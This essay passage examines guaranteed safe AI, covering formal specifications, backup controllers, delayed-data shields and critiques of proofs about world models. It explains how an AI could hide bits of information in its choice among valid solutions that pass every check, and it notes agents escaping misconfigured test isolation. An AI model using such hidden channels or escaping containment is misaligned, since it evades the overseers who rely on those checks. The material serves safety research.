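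Another option is to learn the specification from people's choices, but even unlimited data may not reveal what they want. If a nurse always picks the cheaper of two drugs, and the cheaper drug always has fewer side effects, she could be trying to save money or to protect patients. If she wants to protect patients but the AI learns to save money, it will choose the right drug until someone introduces a cheaper one with worse side effects.

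### Specifying less

Most proponents of guaranteed safe AI therefore want to specify something narrower than harm. One way is to specify how the whole system must behave instead of its parts. A carmaker can't define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but it can require that the car never hit one. This makes the specification much simpler but helps less with the proof, because the carmaker still has to show that the camera's mistakes will not cause a collision.

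Ammann describes another approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler, more conservative one is ready to take over. The engineers only have to prove that the system stays in states from which the simpler controller can still recover it, not that the advanced controller is safe in every respect.

The monitor for the learned car controller allowed the car to accelerate only if the brakes could still stop it in time. This approach depends on having a backup like the brakes. There is no such backup for what a chatbot has already told someone, because a second chatbot cannot make the person forget it.

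An AI might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that passes every check. If 1,024 different delivery schedules meet the specification, the AI can send ten bits of information through its choice of schedule, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To prevent this, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single acceptable answer, but engineers could create one with a tie-breaking rule, such as "the cheapest schedule, and the first in alphabetical order if several cost the same". This would make the proof harder, and an AI that answers a thousand questions could still send up to a thousand bits.

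Even a narrow property can be hard to enforce. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, designed shields to handle delayed data and tested them in a driving simulator. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and its shield receives data that is 0.2 seconds old, the car has moved another 4 metres, and a pedestrian may have moved too. The shield has to allow for everything that could have happened since, so it will sometimes intervene when there is no danger.

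Ammann says guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. It suits electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that people understand well. Ammann also presents it as a way to use AI that exploits human psychology so well that it is unsafe to talk to. One reader, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anybody would specify that an AI must not exploit people in this way. The best answer is probably that people would never talk to the AI and would only receive its solutions to formal problems. That might be enough to run a power grid, but it would rule out much of what people currently pay for.

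### Proofs about a model

A specification also has to refer to a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. Fetzer raised the same problem for ordinary programs in 1988. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke.

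About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 percent, which is worthwhile but does not guarantee a safe landing. Dickson also points out that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were remotely practical, we would already have some.

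Omohundro replied to Dickson that the programme had never claimed to be able to prove arbitrary properties. Engineers can choose what to prove and design the system to make the proof possible. For example, Dalrymple, Omohundro and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a set area. His reply is a good defence of that framework, but a weaker one of his 2023 paper with Tegmark, in which they hoped for proofs that an AI never lies and never invents a bioweapon.

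Dickson also partly misdescribes the programme when he says it seeks proofs that the failure rate is zero. Martinez Suñe replied that it doesn't require such proofs, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Ammann adds that a model can be rough as long as it is *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true. In the hospital example, the limit of 12 doses a day is sound as long as the staff never use more, even though nobody can predict the exact number.

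This also helps answer Dickson's complaint about data. He notes that a Google project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes, so nobody will soon have the measurements to simulate a person exactly. A sound model doesn't need exact measurements if limits on their values are enough.

### Could anyone prove that a virus is harmless?

The most useful example of the two sides' disagreement is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson thinks researchers would have to simulate a new virus inside a complete human body for years to predict what it would do. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

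Ammann replies that this would be necessary only to predict the course of the illness. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers could model each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether it would let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, that would take 90,000 small simulations of a patch of cell membrane. Ammann admits that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to get into cells too.

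This is an improvement on simulating a whole body but still seems optimistic. Two viral proteins might open a cell only by working together, and checking one pair at a time would miss this, just as tools that compared expert-system rules two at a time missed some contradictions. The test also doesn't cover toxins or viruses that destroy crops, and each small simulation would have to be reliable. Hatfield-Dodds thought that biological proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

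Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but to help little with modelling until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with modelling sooner, by suggesting parts of a model and looking for counterexamples while people stay responsible for the result. The recent successes of automated provers don't settle this disagreement, because they come from mathematics and programming, where people have already written down the rules.

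### What a wrong model does to a guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong. If it is wrong, the proof gives no limit at all, so the disaster could be certain. The best overall guarantee is therefore

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001,

or about 1 percent. As in the earlier sum of the ways that harm can get past a proof, a stronger proof would barely change the total.

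The 1 percent is an upper limit, since a wrong model may do no harm. A monitor can lower that limit. If it detects nine out of ten failures of the model early enough for a backup system to take over, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent. One critic, in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, liked the idea of monitoring but thought it would be pointless if people had a guarantee. That is a little unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. But people have to estimate both the 1 percent and the nine out of ten from experience, because the proof cannot supply them, and Butler and Finelli showed how long it takes to observe rare events.

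Assumptions outside a proof do fail in practice. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that ran across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered, so the proofs seem to have worked. Attackers have also broken into verified systems through the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. On some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row can change the data in the next row, even though no program has written to that row. In 2026 AI agents reached real systems from misconfigured tests that were supposed to isolate them.

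The proof may also describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. The user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes using cryptography and special hardware to tie each proof to a particular system. This would make it much harder to substitute a different system, but somebody would still have to trust or inspect the factory that made the hardware.

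A capable AI could make all these errors more dangerous by searching for plans that do well according to the model. Suppose the model wrongly approves one plan in a thousand. An AI that picked an approved plan at random would rarely pick a bad one, but suppose it compares 10,000 plans and chooses the most profitable. About ten of them would be wrongly approved, and these may look especially profitable because the model leaves out what is wrong with them. One might be a cheap chemical process with a poisonous by-product that nobody included in the model. The AI might then choose one of the ten nearly every time, without intending to deceive anyone.
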